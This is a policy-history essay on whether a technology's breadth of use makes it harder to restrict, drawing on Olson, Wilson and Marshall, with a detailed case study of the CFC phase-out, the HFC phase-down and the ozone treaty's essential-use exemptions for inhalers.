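# Breadth of Use and the Politics of Restricting Risky Technologies: CFCs, Farm Antibiotics, Encryption, Gain-of-Function Research and Frontier AI

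## Why the number of beneficial uses might matter

Breadth of use is the number of distinct sectors and kinds of user that benefit from a technology. It varies widely among the risky technologies that governments have tried to restrict. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and only a small number of laboratories do the disputed kind, which makes pathogens more dangerous. Growth promotion, the practice of feeding antibiotics to healthy farm animals so that they gain weight faster, serves a single industry and helps drug-resistant bacteria spread. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were later found to destroy the ozone layer, once cooled refrigerators and buildings, propelled sprays, expanded plastic foam and cleaned electronic parts. Strong encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. It protects almost everyone who banks, shops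 or sends messages by phone, but it also prevents police from reading some criminals' messages.

There are plausible arguments both for and against the idea that having many beneficial uses makes a technology harder to restrict. The question matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a single model can serve programmers, lawyers, teachers and biologists at once.

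One prediction is that restrictions on a widely used technology will fail because each use gives someone a reason to object. If a rule affects twenty industries, all twenty will object, and lawmakers will either drop it or add many exemptions. The opposite prediction is that breadth makes restriction easier. When many users each benefit a little from a technology, each loses only a little without it, so few will fight hard to keep it.

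The many-opponents prediction assumes that people with a reason to object will act on it. The thin-cost prediction assumes that a broad technology has a small stake per user, meaning the amount one user would lose from the restriction. Both assumptions hold in some circumstances and fail in others, and economists and political scientists have a fair idea of which.

### From having a stake to fighting for it

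The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group will usually do nothing for their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is, unless somebody coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for helping.

Suppose a government proposes to restrict a technology, and a $100,000 lobbying effort would lower the odds of the rule passing by one percentage point. A firm that uses the technology would lose $1 million under the rule. The lobbying is therefore worth 1% of that to the firm, or $10,000, so the firm would lose money by paying for it alone. A producer, meaning a company that makes the technology or its key input, would lose $200 million under the rule. The same lobbying is worth $2 million to the producer, twenty times what it costs.

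A thousand such users together stand to lose $1 billion, five times the producer's loss, so lowering the odds by one percentage point is worth $10 million to them. If they split the cost evenly, each would pay $100 for a benefit of $10,000. A purely self-interested user would still refuse. If the others pay, this user gets the better odds for free. If they don't, the user's $100 lowers the odds by only a thousandth of a percentage point (at the same rate), which is worth $10 to that user.

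Olson called a group in this position latent. A privileged group has at least one member with so much at stake that it will pay the whole cost alone if it must. At $100,000 a point, that takes a stake of $10 million. Groups between these two are small enough for members to notice who is shirking, and they may or may not manage to act. Larger groups find it harder to act for three reasons, which add up. Each member gets a smaller share of the gain, any handful of members is less likely to find it worth carrying the rest, and bargaining and running an organisation cost more.

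So the thousand users need someone to organise them. A producer can do it, as the chemical company DuPont did for users of CFCs. A trade association can also do it, by selling its members services they want anyway. Olson's examples include trade statistics, credit references and help with collecting bills. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journal and its help in malpractice suits, and gained political strength as a by-product.

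This complicates the many-opponents prediction. Olson thought individual industries lobby well because most contain few firms. Among 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. Business as a whole, however, is a latent group and has the same trouble organising as anybody else. A technology that matters to one industry may have better defenders than one that matters somewhat to all of them. The effect weakens where the users' industries already have associations, because those industries are already organised.

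Real lobbying costs more than the example allows. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied 538 energy policies that came before the US Congress in 2007 and 2008. Kang estimated that a group with no rivals would have to spend $3 million or more to shift a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points, or about $2.5 million a point. At this price even the producer with $200 million at stake would not lobby alone, since the break-even stake is about $250 million. Lobbying was still worthwhile for energy interests because they worked in coalitions and because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group. The top tenth of the 559 firms and associations accounted for 76% of the spending, and every energy company among them belonged to at least one trade association.

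The effect of lobbying probably varies a good deal from one fight to another. Kang's average effect, 0.05 percentage points, covers hundreds of proposals that mostly died in committee, and the effect on a prominent bill can be much larger. emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. It found that lobbying by both sides lowered the bill's overall chances by 13 percentage points. Firms that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain. This gives some support to the many-opponents prediction, because a new loser would then hurt a bill more than a new winner would help it.

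Users who never lobby may still matter, because many of them vote. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, allows that politicians will look after an unorganised public if they think it is likely to become angry and blame them at the next election. Households could therefore restrain a legislature without lobbying if millions of them would immediately notice the loss of a technology, but not if they would only pay slightly more for a refrigerator.

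### Who bears the cost and who gets the benefit

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified regulatory politics by how a policy's costs and benefits are distributed, which shapes both opposition and support. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, and Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, both describe the scheme. Costs and benefits can each be concentrated (falling heavily on a few) or diffuse (falling lightly on many). In interest-group politics, both are concentrated, and organised camps bargain. In client politics, benefits are concentrated and costs are diffuse, and a small group quietly gets its way at everyone else's expense. In entrepreneurial politics, costs are concentrated and benefits are diffuse, and a rule passes only if a leader or scandal rouses the public against a well-organised opponent. In majoritarian politics, both are diffuse, and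 no group has much reason to fight.

Breadth of use alone does not determine where a technology falls in Wilson's scheme. Restricting a dangerous technology usually has diffuse benefits, since the whole public becomes a little safer. If the technology is narrow, the costs are concentrated and entrepreneurial politics should follow. If it is broad and each user has a small stake, the politics look majoritarian on the users' side. But a broad technology can also come from a few producers, and restricting it then imposes concentrated costs on them as well as diffuse costs on users.

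Two objections to the scheme apply particularly to restrictions. DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck's point that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This is normal when a government proposes to remove a technology and no one knows how good the alternatives will be. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* replaces Wilson's distinction with a simpler one, between sides that have organised and sides that have not, on the ground that politics itself affects who bears the costs. For example, lawmakers change the distribution of costs when they exempt the loudest objectors.

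Concentrated costs also do not guarantee that opponents of a restriction will win. Coglianese and Kagan (2007), in *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, accept that industry's interests tend to carry more weight at the margin than those of a scattered public. But they note that a large body of consumer, environmental, worker-safety and civil-rights regulation passed in the later twentieth century, often at great cost to industry. They attribute this to social movements, competition for votes and a richer public that tolerates less risk.

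Supporters of a restriction may also include people who expect to profit from it. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) named this alliance after two groups that back laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they sell liquor when the bars are shut. For a risky technology, the bootlegger is likely to be a company that sells the replacement.

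### What a restriction costs one user

The replacement also does most to settle the size of a user's stake. A substitute is another way to get the same benefit without the restricted technology. Where one exists, a user's cost increase follows from two numbers. Let s be the share of the product's cost that goes on the restricted input, and let k be the price of the substitute relative to the original. The user stops paying s and starts paying s × k, so the cost of the product rises by

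s × (k − 1).

If an input makes up 0.5% of a product's cost, a substitute that costs five times as much raises the cost of making the product by 2%, and one that costs ten times as much raises it by 4.5%. So even a tenfold price is a fairly minor problem for the user when the input is such a small share of cost. For a firm that spends $50 million a year making the product, the 2% increase comes to $1 million a year, which is the user's stake in the lobbying example.

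The idea is at least as old as Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890), which gives the example of plasterers, whose wages are so small a part of the cost of a house that even a 50% rise would add very little to the total. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that the substitute works as well as the original, in the same quantity and on the same machines. A firm that has to rebuild its production line pays more than s × (k − 1), while one that finds it was using more of the input than it needed pays less, as Marshall's house-buyers do when they settle for less plaster.

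Without a substitute the formula does not apply, because the user loses the whole use. Suppose the same firm earns $10 million a year from the product and cannot make it without the input. Its stake rises from $1 million a year to $10 million, although the input is still only 0.5% of the cost. In the lobbying example, a stake that large is enough for a firm to pay for the whole effort by itself. The thin-cost prediction therefore depends on whether users have substitutes. Restricting a technology with hundreds of uses could cost every user very little, or it could take away something each of them cannot do without.

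Marshall described the demand for a material that several trades need as "composite", the sum of what each trade wants. A producer sells to all of these trades, so each additional use adds to its potential loss from a restriction, however little that use matters to the buyer. A wide range of uses can therefore leave each user with less at stake while increasing the stake of the one company with the means to organise them.

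Lawmakers can break up such a coalition by exempting the users who would suffer most. emLab similarly advises that giving free permits to well-chosen firms improves a climate bill's chances. Whether an exemption works depends on whether the uses are separable, meaning that regulators can identify and police each one on its own. Regulators can tell a can of hairspray from a refrigerator, but it is much harder to weaken encryption for criminals while keeping it strong for banks, since both may rely on the same mathematics. Even where uses are separable, every exemption makes a rule less simple, and Yandle observed that regulators like simple, uniform rules because they leave fewer chances for error and are easier to enforce.

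### Why these four technologies

CFCs, farm antibiotics, encryption and gain-of-function research are useful to compare because their breadth of use varies so widely. Gain-of-function research is a specialised practice in a few laboratories, while billions of people use encryption without noticing. They differ too in the number of producers, the quality of substitutes and how easily regulators can tell one use from another, all of which should also matter in theory. In each case, people outside the transaction bear much of the risk, and governments tried to impose restrictions, leaving a record of who objected.

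Four cases cannot prove a general law, and these four are also a skewed sample because they are well known. Technologies become famous in this way when people fight over them, so the sample leaves out restrictions that nobody resisted and those that no government dared to propose. If breadth of use sometimes protects a technology so well that officials never try to restrict it, the sample misses the cases in which breadth mattered most. The four also differ in decade, country, type of harm and strength of the scientific evidence, and with so few cases, the effect of any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of breadth. Wilson's own volume on regulation had a similar limitation. He admitted that "no particular plan" lay behind its choice of agencies, and he thought a single explanation of regulatory politics was about as helpful as a single explanation of disease.

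Even a small set of cases can disprove the claim that breadth of use always prevents restriction, because a single example of governments phasing out a technology with many uses is enough. The details of each fight, such as who paid for the lobbying and which users dropped out once a substitute appeared, can also show whether the mechanisms that Olson and Marshall described were at work.

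## CFCs: how a coalition of users formed and then split

In the mid-1980s manufacturers were putting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into thousands of products, but in 1992 governments agreed that rich countries would stop nearly all CFC production by 1996. American users had joined the producers in a lobby against restriction in 1980. Most of the users never fought hard, and the producer that had helped to organise them was the first to change sides.

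### What CFCs were for

In the 1920s chemists at General Motors discovered a refrigerant that DuPont later sold as Freon. It was cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. Other uses followed. During the Second World War government researchers found that insecticides worked far better as a fine spray, and makers of personal-care products later adopted the same aerosol can. In the 1960s manufacturers began using CFC-11 to expand plastic foam and CFC-12 to cool cars. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards and computer chips with CFC-113.

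Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, a legal history of American regulation, reports that combined production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, which made up over 80% of the world total, rose by 8.7% a year from 1960 to 1974. At that rate it doubled about every eight years, and peaked at more than 700,000 tonnes. Aerosols were then the largest use, and about four-fifths of the CFCs in American aerosols went into food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics.

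Aerosol use then fell, but by 1986 production of the two chemicals was almost back to its 1974 level because other uses had grown. Refrigeration and air conditioning consumed about 420,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1985, according to an earlier study cited in Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. World consumption of CFC-113, the electronics solvent, reached 276,700 tonnes in 1988.

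CFCs had a very wide range of users but only a few producers. DuPont alone had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

### The aerosol firms leave first

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, the thin scattering of ozone high in the atmosphere that absorbs most harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They drift upward for years until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and is free to start again:

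Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂, then ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

One chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules this way. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer and cataracts, but in 1974 nobody had measured any ozone loss.

DuPont and other chemical companies put $3–5 million into academic research on the theory and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned about the cost of acting early, and a spokesman estimated that the industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. These figures covered the industries' whole contribution, so they would have equaled the cost of a ban only if no user could find a substitute.

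In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other consumer-goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Nangle gives much of the credit to consumers, who had turned away from aerosols and sent Congress large numbers of letters. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required a warning label. Johnson Wax sold to the public under its own name, so it probably had more to lose by angering shoppers than by changing propellants.

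In May 1977 the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed two bans that together would cover every aerosol. The EPA's ban on nonessential aerosols took effect in October 1978, and makers of food, drug and cosmetic sprays had to stop using CFCs that December, except in a few exempted products such as inhalers. By then much of the market had already switched away from CFCs. Regulators could also ban CFCs in sprays without restricting their use in refrigerators or foam.

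The ban left American producers with too many factories. Maxwell and Briscoe found that CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade and that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned CFC sprays too, but the European Economic Community cut their use by only 30% from 1976 levels, so its producers kept selling propellants that DuPont could no longer sell at home. DuPont had this experience in mind when regulation came up again.

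### The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy

In 1977 Congress gave the EPA power to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and so endanger the public. In October 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted a 16% loss of ozone, the agency used that power to give notice of a plan to freeze emissions from the remaining uses of CFCs, which it hoped eventually to ban altogether. The plan threatened refrigeration, foam and electronics firms all at once, and DuPont helped to organise them and the other producers into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. By 1986 the Alliance had about 500 producer and user companies, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), Senate testimony by the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty.

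This looks like a coalition that fits the many-opponents prediction. The EPA never finished the rule, and in 1983 it told Congress that it had no immediate plans to regulate CFCs further. But the Alliance deserves little credit for this. New Academy reports had lowered the predicted loss of ozone to 2–4%, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and the public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that industry hardly needed a lobby by then.

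Falkner also doubts that users did much. Most user industries, he writes, "were not actively involved in the ozone controversy" until after governments had signed the treaty in 1987. This is compatible with a membership of 500, because joining a coalition is a much smaller commitment than paying for a campaign. A firm that spends little on CFCs has good reason to lend its name and leave the work to DuPont, as Olson would expect of a member of a large group. Falkner is also describing Europe, where the producers dealt with governments directly. Company executives often sat on official delegations there, and Benedick's team once came across a European Community negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

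The membership list is therefore good evidence that DuPont could organise users, but only weak evidence that 500 companies were ready to fight. When DuPont changed its position, no large group of users continued the campaign without it.

### DuPont's reversal, 1986 to 1988

DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the later 1970s and found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. It stopped supporting the research in the early 1980s. Customers would not pay more for a replacement while CFCs were still legal, so there was no market for one.

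Pressure for regulation returned through a lawsuit and a scientific discovery. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to act, and the settlement required the agency to propose rules or explain its refusal by May 1987. In 1985, British scientists reported huge seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica. Satellite data confirmed the losses, which reached nearly 60% that October. Scientists disagreed about the cause, but the public found a hole in the ozone layer much more frightening than a slow decline.

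In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reassessed the risk. The company's data showed that growing CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in aerosols. When Steed and McFarland put continued growth into the standard models, almost every scenario ended in significant ozone loss. They advised holding world production at its current level. EPA officials were calling for an immediate cut of 85%, roughly the cut needed just to stop CFC-11 and CFC-12 from building up further in the atmosphere, according to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American rules were coming unless industry acted first.

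A purely American rule would have repeated the damage of the aerosol ban by leaving European companies free to sell what DuPont could not. A treaty would bind them too. A treaty also offered DuPont a more profitable business. CFC-11 and CFC-12 earned little, and DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few companies had the money and skill to make them. CFCs were such a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner that even this increase would barely change the final price, as the cost formula in the previous section implies. Users worried more about the machines they already owned, which ran only on CFCs.

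DuPont officials therefore worked through the Alliance to win users over. In September 1986 they let it announce its support for international limits before DuPont made its own shift public. This order probably mattered because, once the users' own trade body had accepted limits, DuPont could not easily be accused of abandoning its customers, and opponents had lost their most obvious leader. In 1987, when some officials in the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American negotiating position, suggesting among other things that people could wear hats and sunglasses, American industry stayed out of the dispute.

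Twenty-four nations signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrialised countries had to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by about the end of the century, and freeze that of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The limit applied to the five CFCs as a group, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, and a country could divide it among them as it liked. Governments could therefore restrict a few producers and leave refrigerator makers, foam makers and electronics firms to compete for a shrinking supply, instead of ruling on each of thousands of uses.

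DuPont and its customers split six months later. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific review, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, aiming to finish by 2000. Most user industries still regarded the 50% cut as a reasonable compromise. Some of the largest, which had been DuPont's political allies for years, now feared they would be unable to service billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

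### What each group of users did

European aerosol firms had resisted restrictions in the 1970s. At first they hoped for a substitute that would work in the same equipment, and the chemical companies offered them HCFC-22. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone. Then Johnson Wax and a few others began advertising "ozone friendly" sprays without any ozone-depleting chemical, and the rest could no longer defend HCFCs. The industry moved to hydrocarbons, as its American counterpart had done. New filling plants cost more at the start, but hydrocarbons were cheaper than HCFCs. By the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to cut CFCs in aerosols by 90% by the end of 1990, and the chemical companies had lost aerosol firms as customers.

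Electronics firms seemed much less likely to give up their CFCs. They had argued that modern manufacturing depended on CFC-113, and the chemical companies agreed that it would be the hardest CFC to replace. The American military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, specified CFC solvents in its contracts. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small Florida firm, Petroferm, announced a cleaner made from citrus fruit. Nortel, IBM, Motorola and others redesigned their processes, in some cases so that circuit boards no longer needed cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

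Falkner attributes this speed to the industry's position. The solvent made up a tiny part of a circuit board's value, and electronics firms were used to changing their methods every few years and had no close ties to the chemical companies. An environmental manager at one of these firms told Maxwell and Briscoe's team that "the writing was on the wall" and that moving at their own pace was better. The change also cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

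Refrigeration and air-conditioning manufacturers, by contrast, waited. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. They said, correctly, that no drop-in substitute existed, but they also relied on the chemical companies to tell them what was possible. These companies first recommended HCFC-22 and later HFC-134a, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) that contains no chlorine and so does not deplete the ozone layer, but is a powerful greenhouse gas.

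Hydrocarbon cooling was already a third option. In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. Germany's main producers campaigned against the design, then adopted it when buyers wanted it. By 1996 it had 90% of the German market for household refrigerators. American safety rules effectively kept it out of the United States, where manufacturers had already committed themselves to HFC-134a and advertised their products as "CFC-free". The manufacturers' choice of supplier seems to have mattered at least as much as the technical difficulty.

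Sectors that waited longer to switch had more at stake when supplies ran short. American car makers did not plan to start fitting HFC-134a systems until 1994, the year in which DuPont meant to stop making CFCs. About 140 million cars on the road still needed CFCs for servicing. The car makers lobbied for relief, and the government, afraid that motorists would blame it for higher repair bills, asked DuPont to continue production for another year, even though the two had been working together to end it sooner. These users did fight, because they faced losing the use of existing equipment and could not simply pay a little more for a new ingredient.

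### Science, profit and rivalry between firms

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) credits the outcome to an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who advised governments and manufacturers. By influencing the United States and DuPont, they changed the situation facing every other government and firm. The timing of DuPont's decisions fits this account well, since its 1986 shift followed an internal scientific review and its 1988 shift came days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. Benedick also calls science the indispensable element. After the British government stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the ozone hole, American chemical companies paid to continue it.

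But scientific evidence alone cannot explain why firms that read the same research behaved differently. European producers opposed strong limits through most of the 1987 negotiations, although they had the same access to the evidence as DuPont. The evidence also left room for choice. Benedick says that the panel put the role of CFCs beyond dispute, whereas Falkner says that its report did not prove the theory or call for any particular policy. In August 1988, five months after DuPont acted on the panel's findings by making its announcement, the EPA judged them too poorly understood to use in its own models.

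Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to profit, which better explains why it moved first. DuPont had already lost the American aerosol market and had a head start in research. It earned little from its remaining CFC business, which brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987, so leaving was a small risk. DuPont executives denied that profit was the motive, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had in effect made that decision in 1986.

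Still, DuPont did not plan the whole affair as a way to sell new chemicals. It stopped researching substitutes when regulation looked unlikely, and in 1986 it wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. It also gained less than it expected, because electronics firms abandoned its solvent and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and, in 1990, set an eventual ban on HCFC-22. The prospect of profit made DuPont willing to accept a restriction it already thought was coming. Maxwell and Briscoe claim little more than this, and they treat political pressure, science and profit as all necessary.

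Falkner studies the period after 1987, when governments had to decide how fast to cut CFCs. He argues that conflicting interests among firms left governments room to tighten the treaty. One of his best cases is the German producer Hoechst, which followed DuPont in 1988 and announced in April 1989 that it would stop making CFCs by 1995. Solvay, the only other German producer, did the same. The two then urged their government to seek the same limits across Europe, so that competitors could not undercut them. Germany already wanted faster action than Britain and France, and the two firms' support made that position easier to hold.

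The treaty's first major revision, in London in June 1990, shows the same pattern among users. Governments agreed to end production of the five CFCs by 2000. They also added methyl chloroform, another solvent. Its makers objected, but their case had weakened because electronics firms were already managing without such chemicals. HCFCs had more effective defenders, since producers and refrigeration firms both wanted to keep them, and the London text set only a voluntary end date of 2040, or 2020 if possible. At Copenhagen in 1992, governments moved the CFC deadline forward to 1996, but American firms still won permission to use HCFCs in air conditioning for large buildings until 2030.

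Before 1987, when by Falkner's own description the users were mostly idle, the producers' interests and the threat of regulation explain more than his account does. After 1987, the evidence favours Falkner. How quickly each sector gave up CFCs depended on whether it had its own substitute or needed one from the chemical companies, and the treaty tightened fastest where users had already found alternatives. Breadth of use did not hold the users together, because a sector that had found a substitute had no reason to keep defending CFCs for the others.

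### The same lobby and the HFC phase-down

Refrigeration firms that had moved to HFCs eventually faced a second restriction. HFCs do not harm ozone, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. The old Alliance, by now renamed the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, represented the makers and users of HFCs. The Climate Initiatives Platform's *Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy* lists about 100 member businesses, which account for more than 95% of American HFC production and most of the industries that use HFCs.

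This time the lobby spent years asking for regulation. In 2002 it urged the Bush administration and other governments to keep to the Montreal Protocol (ACHR News, *Alliance Urges Continued Support for Montreal Protocol*, 2002). The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy (2007) wrote in support of a House bill on climate and the ozone layer. Later it promised to support policies that would cut world HFC emissions by 80% by 2050, and it backed an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Governments adopted such an amendment at Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

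President Trump never sent the Kigali amendment to the Senate, so the Alliance turned to domestic law. The result was the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, which cuts HFC production by 85% over 15 years. According to E&E News, the Alliance and an air-conditioning trade group had won over a sizeable group of Republican senators with interested companies in their states. An amendment containing the measure still stalled in March 2020, when the chairman of the Senate environment committee objected that it did too little to override state rules. The committee then invited written comments, including some from specialised industries that used small amounts of HFCs, for example in medical aerosols, and feared losing them entirely. Staff reassured them that the law would still allow a small volume for uses without alternatives. Two business groups that usually oppose environmental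 regulation, the National Association of Manufacturers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, helped to broker the final deal.

Users were more visible than they had been in the 1980s. The president of Lennox, an air-conditioner maker, testified for the Alliance at a U.S. House hearing on the bill. Kevin Fay, still the Alliance's director, wrote a joint column, *Hydrofluorocarbons Legislation Would Be a Climate Win Now*, with David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council. In 1986 Doniger had warned that without immediate cuts in CFCs the world would face an emergency that made Chernobyl look minor. The column promised 33,000 new manufacturing jobs and $12.5 billion of investment, whereas in 1975 DuPont had cited jobs as a reason not to regulate.

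Manufacturers wanted the law because they preferred one national rule and wanted to know what to build and by when. A court had struck down part of an earlier federal plan in 2017, and nine states then passed rules of their own. Inside Climate News' *An Unusual Coalition of Environmental and Industry Groups* reported in 2021 that trade associations and environmental groups had filed petitions on the same day asking the EPA to restrict the worst HFCs quickly.

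In 2026 these companies went to court to keep the restrictions. The second Trump administration had given industries five more years to give up some HFCs, which the president announced at the White House alongside supermarket executives. Manufacturers and environmental groups challenged the change, and then California sued too (Chemnick, 2026, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*). A distributors' association called the new deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). In August industry groups asked the appeals court in Washington to speed up the case, arguing that the delay harmed manufacturers who had already invested in complying (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*).

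Companies disagree about the rollback. One Georgia manufacturer, Alta Refrigeration, is suing because it thinks the rollback did not go far enough, McKenna reported in November (*The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, 2026). Companies that have paid to replace HFCs lose money if their competitors are allowed to keep them, while those that have not switched still gain from delay.

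## Exemptions and compliance under the ozone treaty

Governments agreed at Copenhagen in 1992 to end CFC production in rich countries, so they could no longer leave users to compete for a shrinking supply. A few users still had no substitute, and governments had to decide which of them could continue after 1996. They also had to catch anyone who continued without permission.

### The essential-use test

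*Decision IV/25*, from the treaty's administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat, records the test for essential uses that governments agreed at Copenhagen. A use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society. It must also have no substitute that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment, so even a life-saving product fails the test if it has a good substitute.

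New CFCs can be supplied for an essential use only if users have taken every economically feasible step to cut their consumption and emissions, and existing stocks and recycled material cannot meet the need. The stock rule mattered for halons, which are used to extinguish fires. American law allowed new halon production for aviation safety, but no American user ever received permission, partly because existing stocks were large enough, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005), a rule that allocated one year's exemptions.

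The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a group of experts that advises the treaty's member countries, sets out the procedure for essential use exemptions in its *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005). A company must apply through its own government, which decides whether to nominate the use and must submit any nomination by 31 January. The treaty's secretariat passes the nomination to TEAP, which assigns it to a specialist committee. By 30 April, TEAP either recommends the nomination or reports that it cannot. A working group of member countries discusses the report, and the countries then decide at their annual meeting, where they can attach conditions. If they approve the exemption, the government authorises the company to buy the chemical. The company must still find a willing supplier, because an exemption does not oblige anyone to produce the chemical.

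Each exemption covers a fixed quantity of a named chemical for a fixed period. When the period ends, the exemption lapses, and a country that wants more has to nominate the use again and show that there is still no adequate substitute. If the countries approve several years at once, TEAP still reviews the approval each year. Most legal exemptions last until somebody gathers the votes to repeal them. Annual renewal instead puts the burden of organising, which Olson emphasised, on the users who want the exemption.

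Laboratories got easier terms, with a general exemption for the small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals they use in analysis. Governments later removed some uses from the exemption, including tests for oil in water, tests for tar in road materials and forensic fingerprinting.

### How the inhaler exemption closed

A metered-dose inhaler uses a liquefied gas to push a measured puff of medicine into the lungs. For decades that gas was a CFC. The American aerosol ban of 1978 exempted inhalers, and in the 1990s they easily met the treaty's essential-use test because people with asthma needed them and manufacturers had not yet developed CFC-free versions of most of them.

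CFC use in inhalers peaked at around 10,000 tonnes in 1997 and fell to about 300 tonnes in 2013, according to *Succes for the replacement of CFCs by HFCs in pharmaceutical aerosols*, a note from EFCTC, a trade body for fluorocarbon makers. The decline took so long partly because regulators treat an inhaler with a new propellant as a new medicine, so companies had to reformulate each drug and get it approved.

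Governments tightened the conditions for essential-use exemptions over time, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) shows. In 1996 they agreed to ask inhaler makers to show that they were researching CFC-free products, to teach doctors about those products and to package them differently from the old ones. In 2000 they agreed that a CFC inhaler approved after that year would not count as essential unless it met the original criteria itself, which made it hard for new firms to enter the market with CFC inhalers. In 2003 they agreed on a rule to push countries to stop using CFCs in inhalers for salbutamol (albuterol in the United States), a common drug for relieving asthma attacks. From the end of 2005, a rich country would get no CFCs for any inhaler unless it had submitted a plan with a date for ending its requests for CFCs for salbutamol inhalers. Governments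 also limited each manufacturer to one year's stock of CFCs.

The American allocation for 2005 shows who wanted the exemption to end. The member countries had authorised up to 1,902 tonnes, and the EPA allocated 1,820. GlaxoSmithKline, a large inhaler maker, objected, arguing that the EPA should refuse CFCs to companies that were not developing replacements and cut the allowances of any that held more than a year's supply. The Natural Resources Defense Council made similar comments. GlaxoSmithKline already sold a CFC-free salbutamol inhaler and stood to gain if its rivals lost their propellant, so this was a fairly clear example of the alliance that Yandle described.

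The EPA rejected most of these arguments. It said that governments had promised only to request research information from companies, and had never said that a company should lose its allowance for a poor answer. The agency also said that it could not drop salbutamol inhalers until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had ruled that patients no longer needed the CFC versions. But the FDA had just announced, in April 2005, that CFC salbutamol inhalers would stop being essential after 2008. The announcement came less than three months before the meeting for which countries had to submit their plans. The timing suggests that the treaty deadline hurried the FDA, although it could set a date only because CFC-free inhalers were available.

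Developing countries could apply for the same exemption once their own CFC deadline arrived in 2010. By 2014 only China and Russia still had one, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/2* gives their allowances as 235 and 212 tonnes. The member countries complained about delays in converting Russian factories and welcomed Russia's promise not to ask again. The inhaler makers' association expected 2015 to be the last year of exemptions. EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers* confirms that all the former essential uses have moved to ozone-safe alternatives.

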